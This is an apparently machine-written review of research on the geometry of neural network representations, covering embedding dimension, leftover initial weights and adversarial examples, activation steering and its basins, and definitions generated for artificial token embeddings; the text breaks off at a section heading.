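In *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) examined the embedding tables of four language models. For each token (an item in the model's vocabulary), they counted the other tokens within a distance r. On a d-dimensional manifold the count grows as r^d, so its logarithm plotted against the logarithm of r is a straight line with slope d. A significant change of slope is evidence against a smooth, gently curved manifold at that token. They also tested a looser hypothesis, which allows the slope to fall as r grows but not to rise.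 A cable fits this hypothesis because it is three-dimensional up close and one-dimensional from far away.

Few tokens failed either test. The tests rejected the manifold hypothesis at 68 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens and at 33 to 54 tokens in each of the other models. They rejected the looser hypothesis at no more than 19 tokens in any model. Some of the rejected tokens, such as "monitor" and "affect", are words with more than one meaning or grammatical role. The rejections alone are weak evidence for the paper's title, although passing a test does not establish that a token's neighbourhood is smooth.

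The better evidence is that the estimated dimension varies greatly from token to token. In the model Mistral 7B, at short distances, it was below 9 for a quarter of the tokens and above 220 for another quarter. The high estimates are fragile, because in 220 dimensions a radius 1% larger takes in about nine times as many tokens. Even so, a single manifold would have the same dimension everywhere, and a spread this wide is hard to put down to error. (Strictly, as Schulte and Rügamer point out, any finite set of points has dimension zero, so the dispute is about what smooth shape the tokens approximate.)

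### How the geometry changes from layer to layer

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) estimated the dimension of activations in five language models with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. They gave each model thousands of 20-token passages and recorded the activation at the last token, the only one that can reflect the whole passage. The estimates were in the tens. In most of the models, they rose to a peak that began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20.

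Training creates this peak, which was absent from untrained models and grew during the training of a model called Pythia. The peak largely disappeared when the researchers shuffled the words in the text. At about the same depth, the activations became useful for other tasks, such as recognising whether a film review was favourable. The activations at the peak in one model also predicted those at the peak in another, so activations in separately trained models were arranged similarly.

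But the true dimension cannot have risen, because Schulte and Rügamer prove that a layer cannot increase it if the layer is a Lipschitz function, meaning one that stretches distances by no more than some fixed factor. Almost all standard layers are Lipschitz, so they cannot turn a curve into a sheet. The theorem applies to infinitely small neighbourhoods, whereas the estimators use the distances between actual data points. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, which raises the estimate. For example, if a point's two nearest neighbours are at distances 1 and 2, the estimate is 1.4. Adding 5 to both distances raises it to 6.5.

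Schulte and Rügamer found that the estimates closely follow a different quantity, how evenly the variance of the activations is spread over perpendicular directions. The peak Cheng and colleagues found is therefore weaker evidence that the middle layers add degrees of freedom than that they spread passages over more directions. Cheng and colleagues' other results, including the similarity between models, don't depend on what the estimator measures.

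### Curves for single concepts

An activation represents many features of a text at once, and the representations of some features form curves or loops. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) isolated the part of GPT-2's activations that represents the year, for the years 1900 to 1999. The points lay along a winding curve, almost exactly in date order. In an OpenAI model for comparing texts, the representations of colour names formed a loop in the order of the colour wheel, and those of the days of the year formed another.

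Modell and colleagues explain the shapes by assuming that values of the concept and points in activation space correspond one to one and continuously, so a range of values must form a curve and a cycle must form a loop. They explain the bends by what the next layer can compute, starting from weighted sums of the activation's coordinates. If the years lay on a straight line, every weighted sum would be a linear function of the year t. If the activation contains both t and t², a weighted sum can also rise and then fall, which helps to single out the middle of the century. Each extra power of t takes the curve into another dimension. This is a good reason for a curve to bend, but Modell and colleagues offer it as a working hypothesis and do not show that training bends curves for this reason.

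They also relate distance along the curve to distance between concepts. For two activations a and b of length 1, the cosine similarity is 1 − ½‖a − b‖². Suppose that for nearby values it depends only on the distance s between the concepts, as g(s²). Since g(0) = 1, for small s

```
1 − ½‖a − b‖² ≈ 1 + g′(0)·s²,   so   ‖a − b‖ ≈ √(−2g′(0)) · s
```

Adding up many small steps shows that distance along the curve is proportional to distance in the concept, but the straight-line distance between remote points is not. If the curve has coordinates (t, t²), the average of the points for t = 0 and t = 1 is (0.5, 0.5), which is off the curve because the point for t = 0.5 is (0.5, 0.25). Averaging the activations for 1910 and 1990 may therefore give a point that represents no year.

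### Weights that training never changes

Training shapes a network only along the directions that the training data use. This follows from the formula for the gradient. A unit in the first layer computes max(0, w·x), where w·x is the weighted sum of the input's numbers. Let z_j = w·x_j be this sum for the j-th training input. The weights w affect the loss L only through the z_j, so by the chain rule

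```
∇L(w) = c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + c_N x_N,   with c_j = ∂L/∂z_j
```

The coefficients change during training, but the gradient is always a weighted sum of the training inputs. If the inputs all lie in a flat subspace through the origin, so does the gradient. Gradient descent therefore changes the part of w inside the subspace and leaves the part orthogonal to it at its random initial value, however long training lasts. The orthogonal part adds nothing to w·x for any training input, so it doesn't affect the training loss.

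Take three-dimensional inputs whose third coordinate is always 0, and start from w = (0.3, −0.2, 0.5). With the inputs (1, 2, 0) and (−1, 1, 0), coefficients −0.4 and 0.1, and a learning rate of 0.5, one step gives

```
gradient = −0.4·(1, 2, 0) + 0.1·(−1, 1, 0) = (−0.5, −0.7, 0)
new w    = (0.3, −0.2, 0.5) − 0.5·(−0.5, −0.7, 0) = (0.55, 0.15, 0.5)
```

The third weight is still 0.5. Suppose we train two networks from different starting weights. Each computes max(0, w₁·x) − max(0, w₂·x) and assigns the input to one of two classes by the sign of the output. After training, network A has w₁ = (1, 0, 0.8) and w₂ = (−1, 0, −0.9), and network B has w₁ = (1, 0, −0.6) and w₂ = (−1, 0, 0.7). Whenever the third coordinate is 0, both networks output the first coordinate.

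| Input | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.5, 0, 1) | 1.3 | −0.2 |
| (0.5, 0, −1) | −0.4 | 1.1 |

The networks agree on every possible input in the plane but assign different classes to an input one step outside it. No amount of additional data from the plane would change this.

### Small changes that flip the output

With three dimensions and two units, it takes a large step to change the class. Melamed and colleagues proved that a relatively small one is enough in many dimensions, because the leftovers of many units add up. They studied two-layer ReLU networks that sort inputs into two classes, with gradient descent training only the first layer. Suppose that ℓ of the d input directions are orthogonal to the data and that k of the m hidden units are active for a given input. With high probability, the output's slope in the steepest orthogonal direction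 is at least

```
√( kℓ / (2md) )
```

If half the units are active and half the directions are orthogonal, the slope is at least 0.35 for any d. If the slope stayed the same, an output of 5 would fall to zero within a distance of about 14. An input of 150,528 numbers, each about 1 in size, has a length of about 388, so a distance of 14 is less than 4% of the input's length.

Melamed and colleagues also proved that the output changes sign, which a slope at one point doesn't guarantee. A single direction changes the sign for every input in the data subspace, as long as it is reversed for inputs of the other class. This direction is the sum of the orthogonal parts of the units with negative output weights, minus the sum for those with positive ones. Training changes none of these quantities, so anyone with the initial weights and the data subspace could compute the direction before training.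 Another random seed would give another direction, so no one could predict it without knowing the seed. The changed output is also wrong if the class depends only on the input's position within the subspace. This is the clearest case of an arbitrary output, since neither the data nor a shared inductive bias influences the orthogonal parts of the weights.

The second proof applies only when there are far more orthogonal directions than hidden units. For inputs with 3,072 numbers, this allows at most about eight hidden units. Melamed and colleagues regard this as a limitation of the proof technique, and their experiments with larger networks support this view.

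The derivation suggests two remedies. Starting from smaller weights leaves smaller leftovers. Penalising the sum of squared weights multiplies every leftover by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the penalty. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, common values for image classifiers, the leftovers shrink to 37% of their initial size after 20,000 steps and to below 1% after 100,000.

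Melamed and colleagues projected MNIST digits onto 32 dimensions, trained three-layer networks on them, and tested the effect of smaller initial weights. For each digit, they searched for the smallest change that would alter the network's label. Networks with smaller initial weights withstood larger changes orthogonal to the data, and larger changes overall. The initial weights made almost no difference for changes within the 32 dimensions.

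### Curved data and deeper layers

Real data usually vary at least slightly in every direction. The gradient can point anywhere in the subspace that the training inputs span, and if the data manifold is curved, this subspace has more dimensions than the manifold. For example, a circle is one-dimensional, but its points span a plane. In MNIST, some pixels near the edge are black in every training image, so the weights attached to them stay exactly at their initial values. In CIFAR-10, most directions have a little variance, so training changes the weights along them slowly.

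Melamed and colleagues leave open whether trained networks must also be fragile off curved manifolds. They cite earlier experiments, on both realistic and artificial data, in which the boundary between classes stayed so close to the data manifold that tiny steps off it changed the predicted label. The choice of optimiser also matters. Adam, a widely used alternative to plain gradient descent, rescales each coordinate of the gradient separately, so its steps can leave the data subspace unless the unused directions are individual coordinates, like the black pixels.

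The same algebra applies to deeper layers, with the previous layer's activations in place of the inputs. Those activations change during training, so a weight vector keeps its initial value only in directions that they never enter. A language model's embedding table is an exact case, because looking up a token is equivalent to giving a first layer an input of 1 for that token and 0 for all the others. If a token never occurs in the training text, its row in a separate input table receives no gradient and stays random, though a penalty on the weights may shrink it.

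### Errors that networks share

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a network fail. Adversarial examples often transfer to other networks, even ones with different architectures. Such transfer would be rare if leftover random weights were the only cause of the failures.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed an explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They altered CIFAR-10 images slightly so that a trained network would assign each one to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled the image with that class. Most of the labels now looked wrong to a person. A picture of a dog might be labelled "ship", for example. Yet a new network trained only on these images correctly classified about 63% of ordinary test images. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in pictures of real ships, though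 people don't notice them. Separately trained networks can learn the same patterns from the same data, which would explain why they make the same errors. Architectures that learned more from the relabelled images were also easier to fool with adversarial examples made for another network.

Not all adversarial examples are like this. In a reply, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that fooled one network but not others, and that taught a new network nothing useful about ordinary images. Both kinds are compatible with Melamed and colleagues' experiment, where smaller initial weights protected against changes orthogonal to the data but not against changes within it. Networks trained with a penalty on their weights also have adversarial examples, so weights left over from initialisation are unlikely to be the main cause in practice.

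In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) looked for the opposite failure, large changes to an input that do not affect a network's response. They adjusted noise until a network's activations at a chosen layer matched those for a natural image or sound, and called the result a model metamer. People usually could not recognise metamers matched at a late layer, and other networks often couldn't either. The changes that do not affect a network's response are therefore largely peculiar to that network, although it agrees with other networks on natural inputs. These differences between networks need not come from untrained weights, because training can also produce them.

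### Predicting failure from familiar classes

If training reduces the number of directions a network responds to, the geometry of its activations for familiar classes might predict how well it will do on new ones. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, varying the architecture, learning rate, weight penalty, optimiser and random seed, and all the networks reached 88% to 95% accuracy on test images. These networks have no outputs for the classes of CIFAR-100, so they froze each network and trained a new linear classifier on its last hidden activations to recognise those classes. The new classifier's accuracy measures how well the activations separate unfamiliar classes.

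The activations for one class form a cloud of points. A simple measure of its dimension is the participation ratio, computed from the variances λ₁, λ₂, … along the cloud's perpendicular axes:

```
(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)
```

It equals 3 if the variance is equal along three axes and zero along the rest. Chou and colleagues prefer a related measure, the effective dimension, which gives more weight to the points that matter for separating the classes. The effective dimension comes from a theory of how many random directions one must keep for two clouds to remain separable by a flat boundary at least half the time. Utility, a second measure from the same theory, is low when a network has compressed the clouds without making them easier to separate.

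Networks with a higher effective dimension on the familiar classes did better on the new ones. Chou and colleagues report these correlations with accuracy on CIFAR-100:

| Architecture | Accuracy on familiar classes | Effective dimension |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| VGG | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| MobileNet | 0.12 | 0.94 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.45 | 0.95 |

In their interpretation, a network with very compressed classes has kept only the few features those classes require. This holds only among networks that have learned the original task well, because untrained networks have high-dimensional clouds and generalise poorly.

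A harder test used public ImageNet models that each come with two sets of weights, the newer of which is always more accurate on ImageNet. Chou and colleagues predicted which set would do better on nine other image datasets, including flowers, cars and skin lesions. When both effective dimension and utility clearly favoured one set, the prediction was right in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. Choosing by ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time. That gap overstates the value of the geometric measures, because the older weights usually did better. Always choosing them would have been right in 85 of the same 126 comparisons, or 67%. The predictions were poor for the two largest vision transformers, with one of nine correct for one model and four of nine for the other.

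The best measure may depend on the experiment. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025), attributed failure on CIFAR-100 to clouds becoming wider and their spread becoming more aligned with their centres. *Generalizable Representation Geometry for Grating Stimuli in Primary Visual Cortex* describes a decoder trained to read the orientation of striped patterns from the activity of neurons in mice, using only part of the range of orientations. Its performance on the remaining orientations did correlate with the dimension of the manifold that the neural activity formed, and also with the manifold's curvature.

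When Chou and colleagues tested their classifiers on corrupted versions of the familiar images instead of new classes, the relation with dimension no longer held. Ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor, though not for every type of corruption.

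## What language models do with activations that no text produces

To produce activations that no text produces, researchers change a model's activations directly, because even a nonsense prompt is text made of tokens from the model's vocabulary. A language model keeps a list of numbers for each token, and every layer adds its output to those numbers. Researchers can stop the model after any layer, replace one token's list with numbers of their choice, run the remaining layers and compare the output with that of an ordinary run.

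Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to the activation at one or more tokens. A common steering vector for refusal is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones.

### Points that no prompt reaches

A model with a limited context length accepts a finite number of prompts, and each produces one activation at a given layer and token. These activations are isolated points in a continuous space, and Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, call the space between them "holes". Under mild assumptions about the model's units and starting weights, they prove that a steered activation has zero probability of matching one that any prompt produces. The proof covers steering vectors computed from differences of averages. Someone could design a vector that forces a match with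 another prompt at one token, but the match would almost surely fail at the next token.

The theorem does not give the distance between a steered activation and the nearest natural one. Random noise of one part in a billion would also move a natural activation to a point that no text produces, but the output would barely change. The effect of a larger move depends on its distance and direction, and experiments have to measure it.

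### Stable regions

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, measured how a model's output changes along the straight line between two natural activations. They took the activations A and B that two prompts produce at their last token after the first layer. They then ran the first prompt, replaced A with a point part of the way to B, and recorded how far the final activation moved:

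```
d(α) = ‖ F(A) − F(A + α·(B − A)) ‖
```

F is the remaining layers, and α runs from 0 to 1. If the output of those layers changed in proportion to the change in their input, d would increase linearly with α.

Two prompts described a house at the end of a street, one ending in "was very" and the other in "was in". The model's top predictions for the next word were "quiet" and "a". As the activation was moved from the first prompt's to the second's, the output of the small model Qwen2-0.5B hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. Janiak and colleagues conclude that each activation lies in a stable region, where small changes have little effect, and that the jump marks the boundary. For prompts with similar meanings, such as those ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the change in output rose almost in a straight line, and they infer that the two activations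 share a region. This inference is weaker because they scaled every curve to end at 1, which hides how small the total change was.

They repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from books, using models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. In untrained models the curves were close to straight lines, and the jump became steeper as training went on, so the regions come from training and not from the architecture alone. The jump was also steeper in larger models. Several other model families gave similar results, but Gemma did not.

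The stable regions are also much larger than the linear pieces of a ReLU network, which end wherever a unit switches on or off. Moving Qwen2-0.5B's activations from those of one prompt to those of another seemed to cross a single boundary between stable regions, while hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer changed sign.

The stability of GPT-2's output depends on the starting point in activation space. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) moved away from natural activations and from random points drawn from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance. They could move further from the natural activations before the output changed by a set amount.

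They also built activations with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an activation down into a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. When they matched how common the directions were and the angles between them to those in a real activation, the constructed activations passed one test of naturalness. Moving a natural activation towards one of them produced a jump after about 43 steps on average, compared with 41 steps towards another natural activation and 52 towards a Gaussian draw. But they failed another test, because the output was less stable around them than around natural activations.

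### Errors along features and between them

Stable regions may exist because models have to remove errors they create themselves. Language models seem to represent more features than an activation has dimensions by giving each feature a direction nearly perpendicular to the others, which researchers call superposition. An active feature then also produces a weak signal along other features' directions, and later layers need to suppress these weak signals without losing the real ones. If they do, a push along one feature's direction should start to affect the output at a smaller size than a push divided between two features.

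Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this prediction by rotating an activation a towards a direction d while keeping its length fixed:

```
a(α) = cos α · a + sin α · ‖a‖ · d
```

Here d has length 1 and is perpendicular to a. They increased the angle α until the change near the end of the model passed a threshold, then repeated this for mixtures of two directions. If s₁ and s₂ are the sines of the threshold angles for the two pure directions, and s is the sine for a mixture with proportions cos φ and sin φ, the results fit the equation

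```
(s·cos φ / s₁)^p + (s·sin φ / s₂)^p = 1
```

When p = 2, splitting the push between directions makes no difference after adjusting for the model's sensitivity to each one. When p is larger, a mixture has to go further to reach the threshold. If two directions have the same threshold angle, the sine of the threshold angle for an even mixture is 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times the sine for either direction alone.

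Averaging the differences between paired sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" gave directions that probably correspond to features. In Gemma-2-9B, these directions had a median p of 2.30, compared with 2.19 for directions from a sparse autoencoder and 2.02 for both random directions and differences between unrelated activations. The paired-sentence directions also had values above 2 in five other models.

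The effect is consistent but small, since at p = 2.3 an even mixture needs a sine only 5% larger. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that their directions match the true features imperfectly, which would lower p. In a toy network whose features they knew, p was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions and between 2.3 and 2.6 for moderately misaligned ones. A stronger effect in language models is therefore plausible, but the toy network had only two layers and an unusual kind of unit. They also acknowledge another explanation, that later layers move any small displacement back towards a manifold of natural activations.

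### Circles through activation space

Finlayson and colleagues compared natural and synthetic activations in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. Their probe is a circle around the origin that passes through an activation x:

```
γ(θ) = ‖x‖ · ( x̂·cos θ + u·sin θ )
```

Here x̂ is x scaled to length 1, and u is a perpendicular direction, also of length 1. They ran points on the circle through one or more layers and measured growth and speed. Growth is the activation's length after the layers divided by its length before. Speed is how fast the result moves as θ changes, so low speed means that the layers squeeze nearby points together. They chose a circle because every point on it has the same length. Along a straight line, the activation eventually becomes very long, and in models that normalise what each layer adds, the layers then do little more than add a constant.

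The synthetic activations were of three kinds: random directions with natural lengths, the shuffled activations described earlier, and draws from a Gaussian with the mean and covariance of natural activations. The Gaussian draws are the hardest to tell from natural activations because they also reproduce the correlation between every pair of coordinates. Any remaining difference must come from structure that the mean and covariance don't capture, such as clusters or curves.

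At most layers, natural activations grew moderately in length, while points further round the circle grew much more. Natural activations often sat on a small peak within this low-growth basin. The random directions fell outside the basin. The shuffled and Gaussian activations fell inside it, but not on a peak, and at many layers they became shorter. This is surprising because of how lengths add up. If a layer adds v to an activation x, the new length is given by

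```
‖x + v‖² = ‖x‖² + 2·x·v + ‖v‖²
```

In thousands of dimensions, an unrelated v would be almost perpendicular to x. The middle term would then be close to zero, and the activation would become longer. It can become shorter only if v points partly against x, which means the layer cancels part of the synthetic activation.

Growth alone separated 128 natural activations from 128 synthetic Gaussian ones, though not at every layer. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen natural activation scores higher than a randomly chosen synthetic one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The last column uses a different score, the height of the barrier between two activations.

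| Model | Growth, best layer | Growth, worst layer | Barrier between pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.983 | 0.555 | 0.963 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.997 | 0.618 | 0.984 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.965 | 0.478 | 0.938 |

Picking the best of about fifteen layers inflates a score, but with samples of this size, chance alone would rarely take it above 0.6. The difference is real in the middle layers of each model and mostly gone by the last ones.

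Finlayson and colleagues inserted synthetic activations at one layer and followed them through later ones. Growth gradually approached the natural rate. The random directions moved into a low-growth basin almost at once. The researchers interpret this as error correction spread over many layers. The drift could have a simpler cause, since every layer adds its own output to the list and the inserted numbers make up a shrinking share of the total. A natural growth rate also doesn't show that the activation now represents anything a text could have produced.

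### Barriers between activations

A circle can also pass through two activations. When both were natural, speed was low near each and peaked at a barrier between them, so the layers compressed the region around each activation and pushed the two regions apart. Most pairs of synthetic activations had no such barrier. This agrees with the jumps that Janiak and colleagues found along straight lines, and it suggests that steering works by moving an activation over a barrier into another basin.

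In Llama 3 8B Instruct, activations from refusals and from compliant answers fell into different basins along the refusal direction. Finlayson and colleagues asked the model why the sky is blue and moved the activation into the refusal basin only at the first token of the answer. The model refused, and later activations tended to fall in the refusal basin without further steering.

English, Chinese and Greek text also occupied separate basins in Llama 3.1 8B, and the English basin was the largest. To make the model continue English text in Chinese, the researchers added the difference between the average Chinese and English activations. They compared a fixed steering strength, tuned on 1,000 activations from English Wikipedia, with a strength chosen for each activation to move it to the point of lowest speed in the neighbouring basin. To get an upper limit on performance, they also tried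 every strength for each token and used the best one.

| Share of top predictions in Chinese | Wikipedia text | Other web text |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed strength, untuned | 59.2% | 58.6% |
| Fixed strength, tuned | 68.1% | 74.8% |
| Strength set by the basin | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| Best strength for each token | 79.1% | 82.4% |

On the web text, using the basins closed about 40% of the gap between the fixed strength and the upper limit. On Wikipedia, where the researchers had tuned that strength, it closed only about 9%. The basins therefore contain usable information about where to steer, especially on text unlike the tuning data, but their lowest points are often not the best targets.

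### Straight and curved paths

If the activations for different years lie on a curve, the average of two of them may not represent any year. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested what Llama 3.1 8B outputs for such in-between activations. They asked it questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and averaged the activations at layer 28 over all questions with the same answer. The seven averages formed a loop in the order of the week, and the researchers fitted a smooth curve through them.

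They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs, meaning the probabilities it gave to the seven days and to all other tokens together. These also formed a loop, because the model put most of the probability on one day and much of the rest on its neighbours. To measure the distance between two outputs p and q, they used the Hellinger distance, which takes the square root of every probability first:

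```
‖√p − √q‖ / √2
```

Distances along the activation curve matched distances along the output curve better than straight-line distances between activations did. The same was true for months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages.

| Concept | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight line | Unnatural output, along the curve | Unnatural output, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
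| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The high correlations are not very informative, because any two curves that pass through the same values in the same order, at fairly even spacing, would give a correlation close to 1. The low correlations for straight lines are more informative. If the weekdays formed a regular seven-sided figure, straight-line distances would have a correlation of 0.99 with distances around it, so the real loop must be bent or uneven.

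The last two columns come from a steering experiment. Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the model's activation with each of 50 points along a path from one average activation to another, and added up how far the outputs strayed from the output curve. When the path followed the activation curve from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer changed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. On straight paths, probability jumped between non-adjacent days, and unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any single answer.

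Part of this result follows from the design, because the curve passes through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, where the model should name those days. To avoid this problem, the researchers also ran the experiment in reverse. They chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that produce those outputs, without using the activation curve. For weekdays, the activations they found followed the activation curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the R² was only 0.47, compared with 0.24 for a straight line, which suggests that an activation can be some distance from the curve and still produce a natural output.

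*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect with numbers. The researchers gave Llama 3.2 long lists of random numbers from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100, and the model's predictions for the next number came to match that bell curve. As the mean changed from 300 to 700, the activations followed a curved path. Steering the activations partway along a straight line from 300 to 700 produced predictions centred on 500 but spread too widely. Steering along the curve kept the spread much closer to 100.

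Text can also produce predictions that are too wide. When Sarfati and colleagues switched the mean from 300 to 700 partway through a list, the model's predictions became wider for about 300 tokens before settling. The straight path leaves the curve for a known standard deviation of 100, but it may still pass near activations that text produces when the evidence is mixed.

### Why strong steering damages text

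Strong steering often makes a model's text incoherent. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that steering pushes activations so far from the manifold of natural ones that later layers can no longer process them reliably. The experiments used pairs of answers to the same question, one showing a trait and the other showing its opposite. They measured preference as the logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities, and utility as log(P/(1 − P)), where P is the sum of those probabilities.

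As steering became stronger, preference rose in roughly a straight line and then levelled off. Utility was highest with almost no steering and fell in both directions. Xu and colleagues describe the fall with a factor that depends on the steering strength m:

```
D(m) = ( 1 + (m − m₀)² / L )^(−p)
```

On this interpretation, m₀ is the strength at which the steered activation meets the manifold, and L and p determine how fast the damage grows as the activation moves away from it. Most of the fitted curves had an R² above 0.95, but this is weak evidence for the explanation because nobody measured the distance to the manifold. The formula has three adjustable constants on each side of zero, plus two for scale and offset, so it could fit almost any smooth decline. P could also fall because the model had become more likely to give a third answer that was just as good. The comparisons of straight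 and curved paths are better evidence because they change only the route between fixed start and end points.

*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes models that go off topic under steering and then correct themselves within the same answer, while the steering continues. During the off-topic part, internal features linked to self-correction were 4.4 times as active as in ordinary answers. After the correction they were still 2.1 times as active, so the models had probably compensated for the disturbance without removing it.

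Models can sometimes also report that their activations have been disturbed. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026), models read two copies of a sentence and identified the copy whose activations the researchers had altered. When the altered copy came second, most models gave it a higher probability than an unaltered copy, so it did not stand out as improbable text. The paper speculates that models may track how far activations are from the natural manifold.

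### Definitions for words that do not exist

An experimenter can also insert unfamiliar numbers at the model's input by replacing a token's embedding. Matthew Watkins did this with GPT-J, an open language model with 50,257 tokens and embeddings of 4,096 numbers, in a series of posts that began in 2023 with *Mapping the semantic void*. He gave the model the prompt "A typical definition of '…' is", with an artificial embedding between the inner quotation marks, and recorded how it continued. He tried 100 random points at each of 112 distances from the centroid, the average of all the token embeddings. Almost all real tokens lie between 0.9 and 1.1 from the centroid.

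| Distance from the centroid | Common definitions |
|---|---|
| 0 | A person who is not a member of a group |
| 0.5 to 1 | A person who is a member of a group |
| About 2 to 200 | Holes and small, round, flat or pointed things, among many other subjects |
| Beyond 500 | A person who belongs to a group with a common characteristic |

The definitions were most varied at distances of 5 to 10, well outside the region of real tokens. Royal families, religious groups and "yellowish-white" objects recurred. Watkins suggested that the layers of themes looked like a primitive system of categories inside the model, but said he had no explanation for them.

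Watkins was struck that the tokens lie in a thin shell around the centroid and in another around the origin. Commenters pointed out that random points in many dimensions lie in a thin shell around any reference point, as the Gaussian samples described earlier do. The centroid is 1.718 from the origin. A token is about 1 from the centroid, in a direction almost perpendicular to the line from the origin to the centroid. Its distance from the origin should therefore be about √(1.718² + 1²) = 1.99, and the measured average is about 2.

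Commenters also objected that Watkins had ignored layer normalisation. GPT-J's layers normalise each activation before using it, so mainly the activation's direction matters. The centroid is about 1.718 from the origin, so the angle between it and a random point at distance r from it is about arctan(r/1.718), which is 3° at a distance of 0.1 and 30° at 1. Points very close to the centroid therefore give the first layer nearly the same input, which would explain why the definitions there hardly vary.

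The angle is already 80° at a distance of 10 and can never exceed 90°, so it changes too little to explain why the definitions become generic again beyond 500. Each layer adds its output to the embedding as it was before normalisation, at its full length. These outputs don't grow with the embedding, so they barely change an embedding of length 500. Later layers therefore receive nearly the same direction as the first layer and cannot build on earlier layers' outputs. This could explain why the definitions vary less at large distances, but not why they use those particular words.

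### Content or a default

Watkins later tested fifteen more open models from four families and found many of the same definitions. "A person who is not a member of the clergy" appeared in models from the GPT-2, Pythia, OpenLLaMA, Mistral and StableLM series. Eight of the sixteen models, including GPT-J, produced an identical definition about someone outside the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. But far from the centroid, both GPT-2 models and the three largest Pythia models produced nonsense.

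GPT-3's embeddings were not public, but Watkins could use its glitch tokens. These vocabulary items were so rare in the training text that their embeddings had probably changed little from their random starting values. For the token "SolidGoldMagikarp", GPT-3 returned "a person who is not a member of the dominant culture".

Watkins then left the space between the quotation marks empty, so that the prompt contained only ordinary tokens. GPT-J's most likely answer was "A person who is a member of a group", and someone with access to GPT-4's base model, the version before any training as an assistant, reported the same answer. He took this as evidence against the explanation from layer normalisation. The result shows that the phrase can appear without any strange embedding, but normalisation may still explain why embeddings near the centroid give the model so little information, much as empty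 quotation marks do.

The vague definitions are therefore more likely a default than a sign of what particular points encode. Unlike the optimal constant solution, which ignores the input entirely, this default still depends on the rest of the prompt. When nothing indicates which word to define, the model continues with words that often begin a definition. Always choosing the most likely next word, as Watkins did for the empty quotation marks, makes such answers more common. Each word is likely given the words before it, even if the whole sentence ends up oddly specific.

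Changing the prompt tests whether these points have a meaning of their own. With "According to the dictionary, '…' means", the model defined about 90% of points at a distance of 0.1 from the centroid as "to be" or "to become", and none as a person outside a group. If the points had their own meaning, rewording the prompt should not have changed the definition from a kind of person to a verb.

At distances of 5 to 10, different points give different and often detailed definitions, including one of a soft fur from the European hedgehog. Moving a point by 0.1 in a random direction usually left its definition unchanged. These definitions probably depend on chance overlaps between a random direction and the directions that the model uses for real words. The general themes are predictable and shared by many models, but the definition at a particular point is probably arbitrary. Testing this by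 retraining GPT-J from another random start would be difficult, because the new model would arrange its embeddings differently and points in the two spaces would not correspond.

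## New combinations of familiar concepts

A model's training images may include cows and beaches but no cow on a beach. A photograph of that scene still has a correct description, so people can mark the model's answer right or wrong. They can't do this when a model defines a random embedding, because no correct definition exists. Researchers call the correct handling of new combinations of familiar concepts compositional generalisation.

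### The concept grid

Suppose k concepts, such as colour, shape and size, describe every image, and each concept takes one of n values. The possible combinations form a grid with n^k cells. Six concepts with ten values each give a million cells but only 60 values to learn. Training data usually cover few of the cells. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) found that most possible adjective-noun pairs never occur in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images from the web. "Melted apple" is among the pairs that are rare or absent.

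An image from an unseen cell is off-distribution because the training distribution never produces its combination of concept values. But checking one concept at a time would reveal nothing unusual, since each value occurs in training.

### When the parts add up

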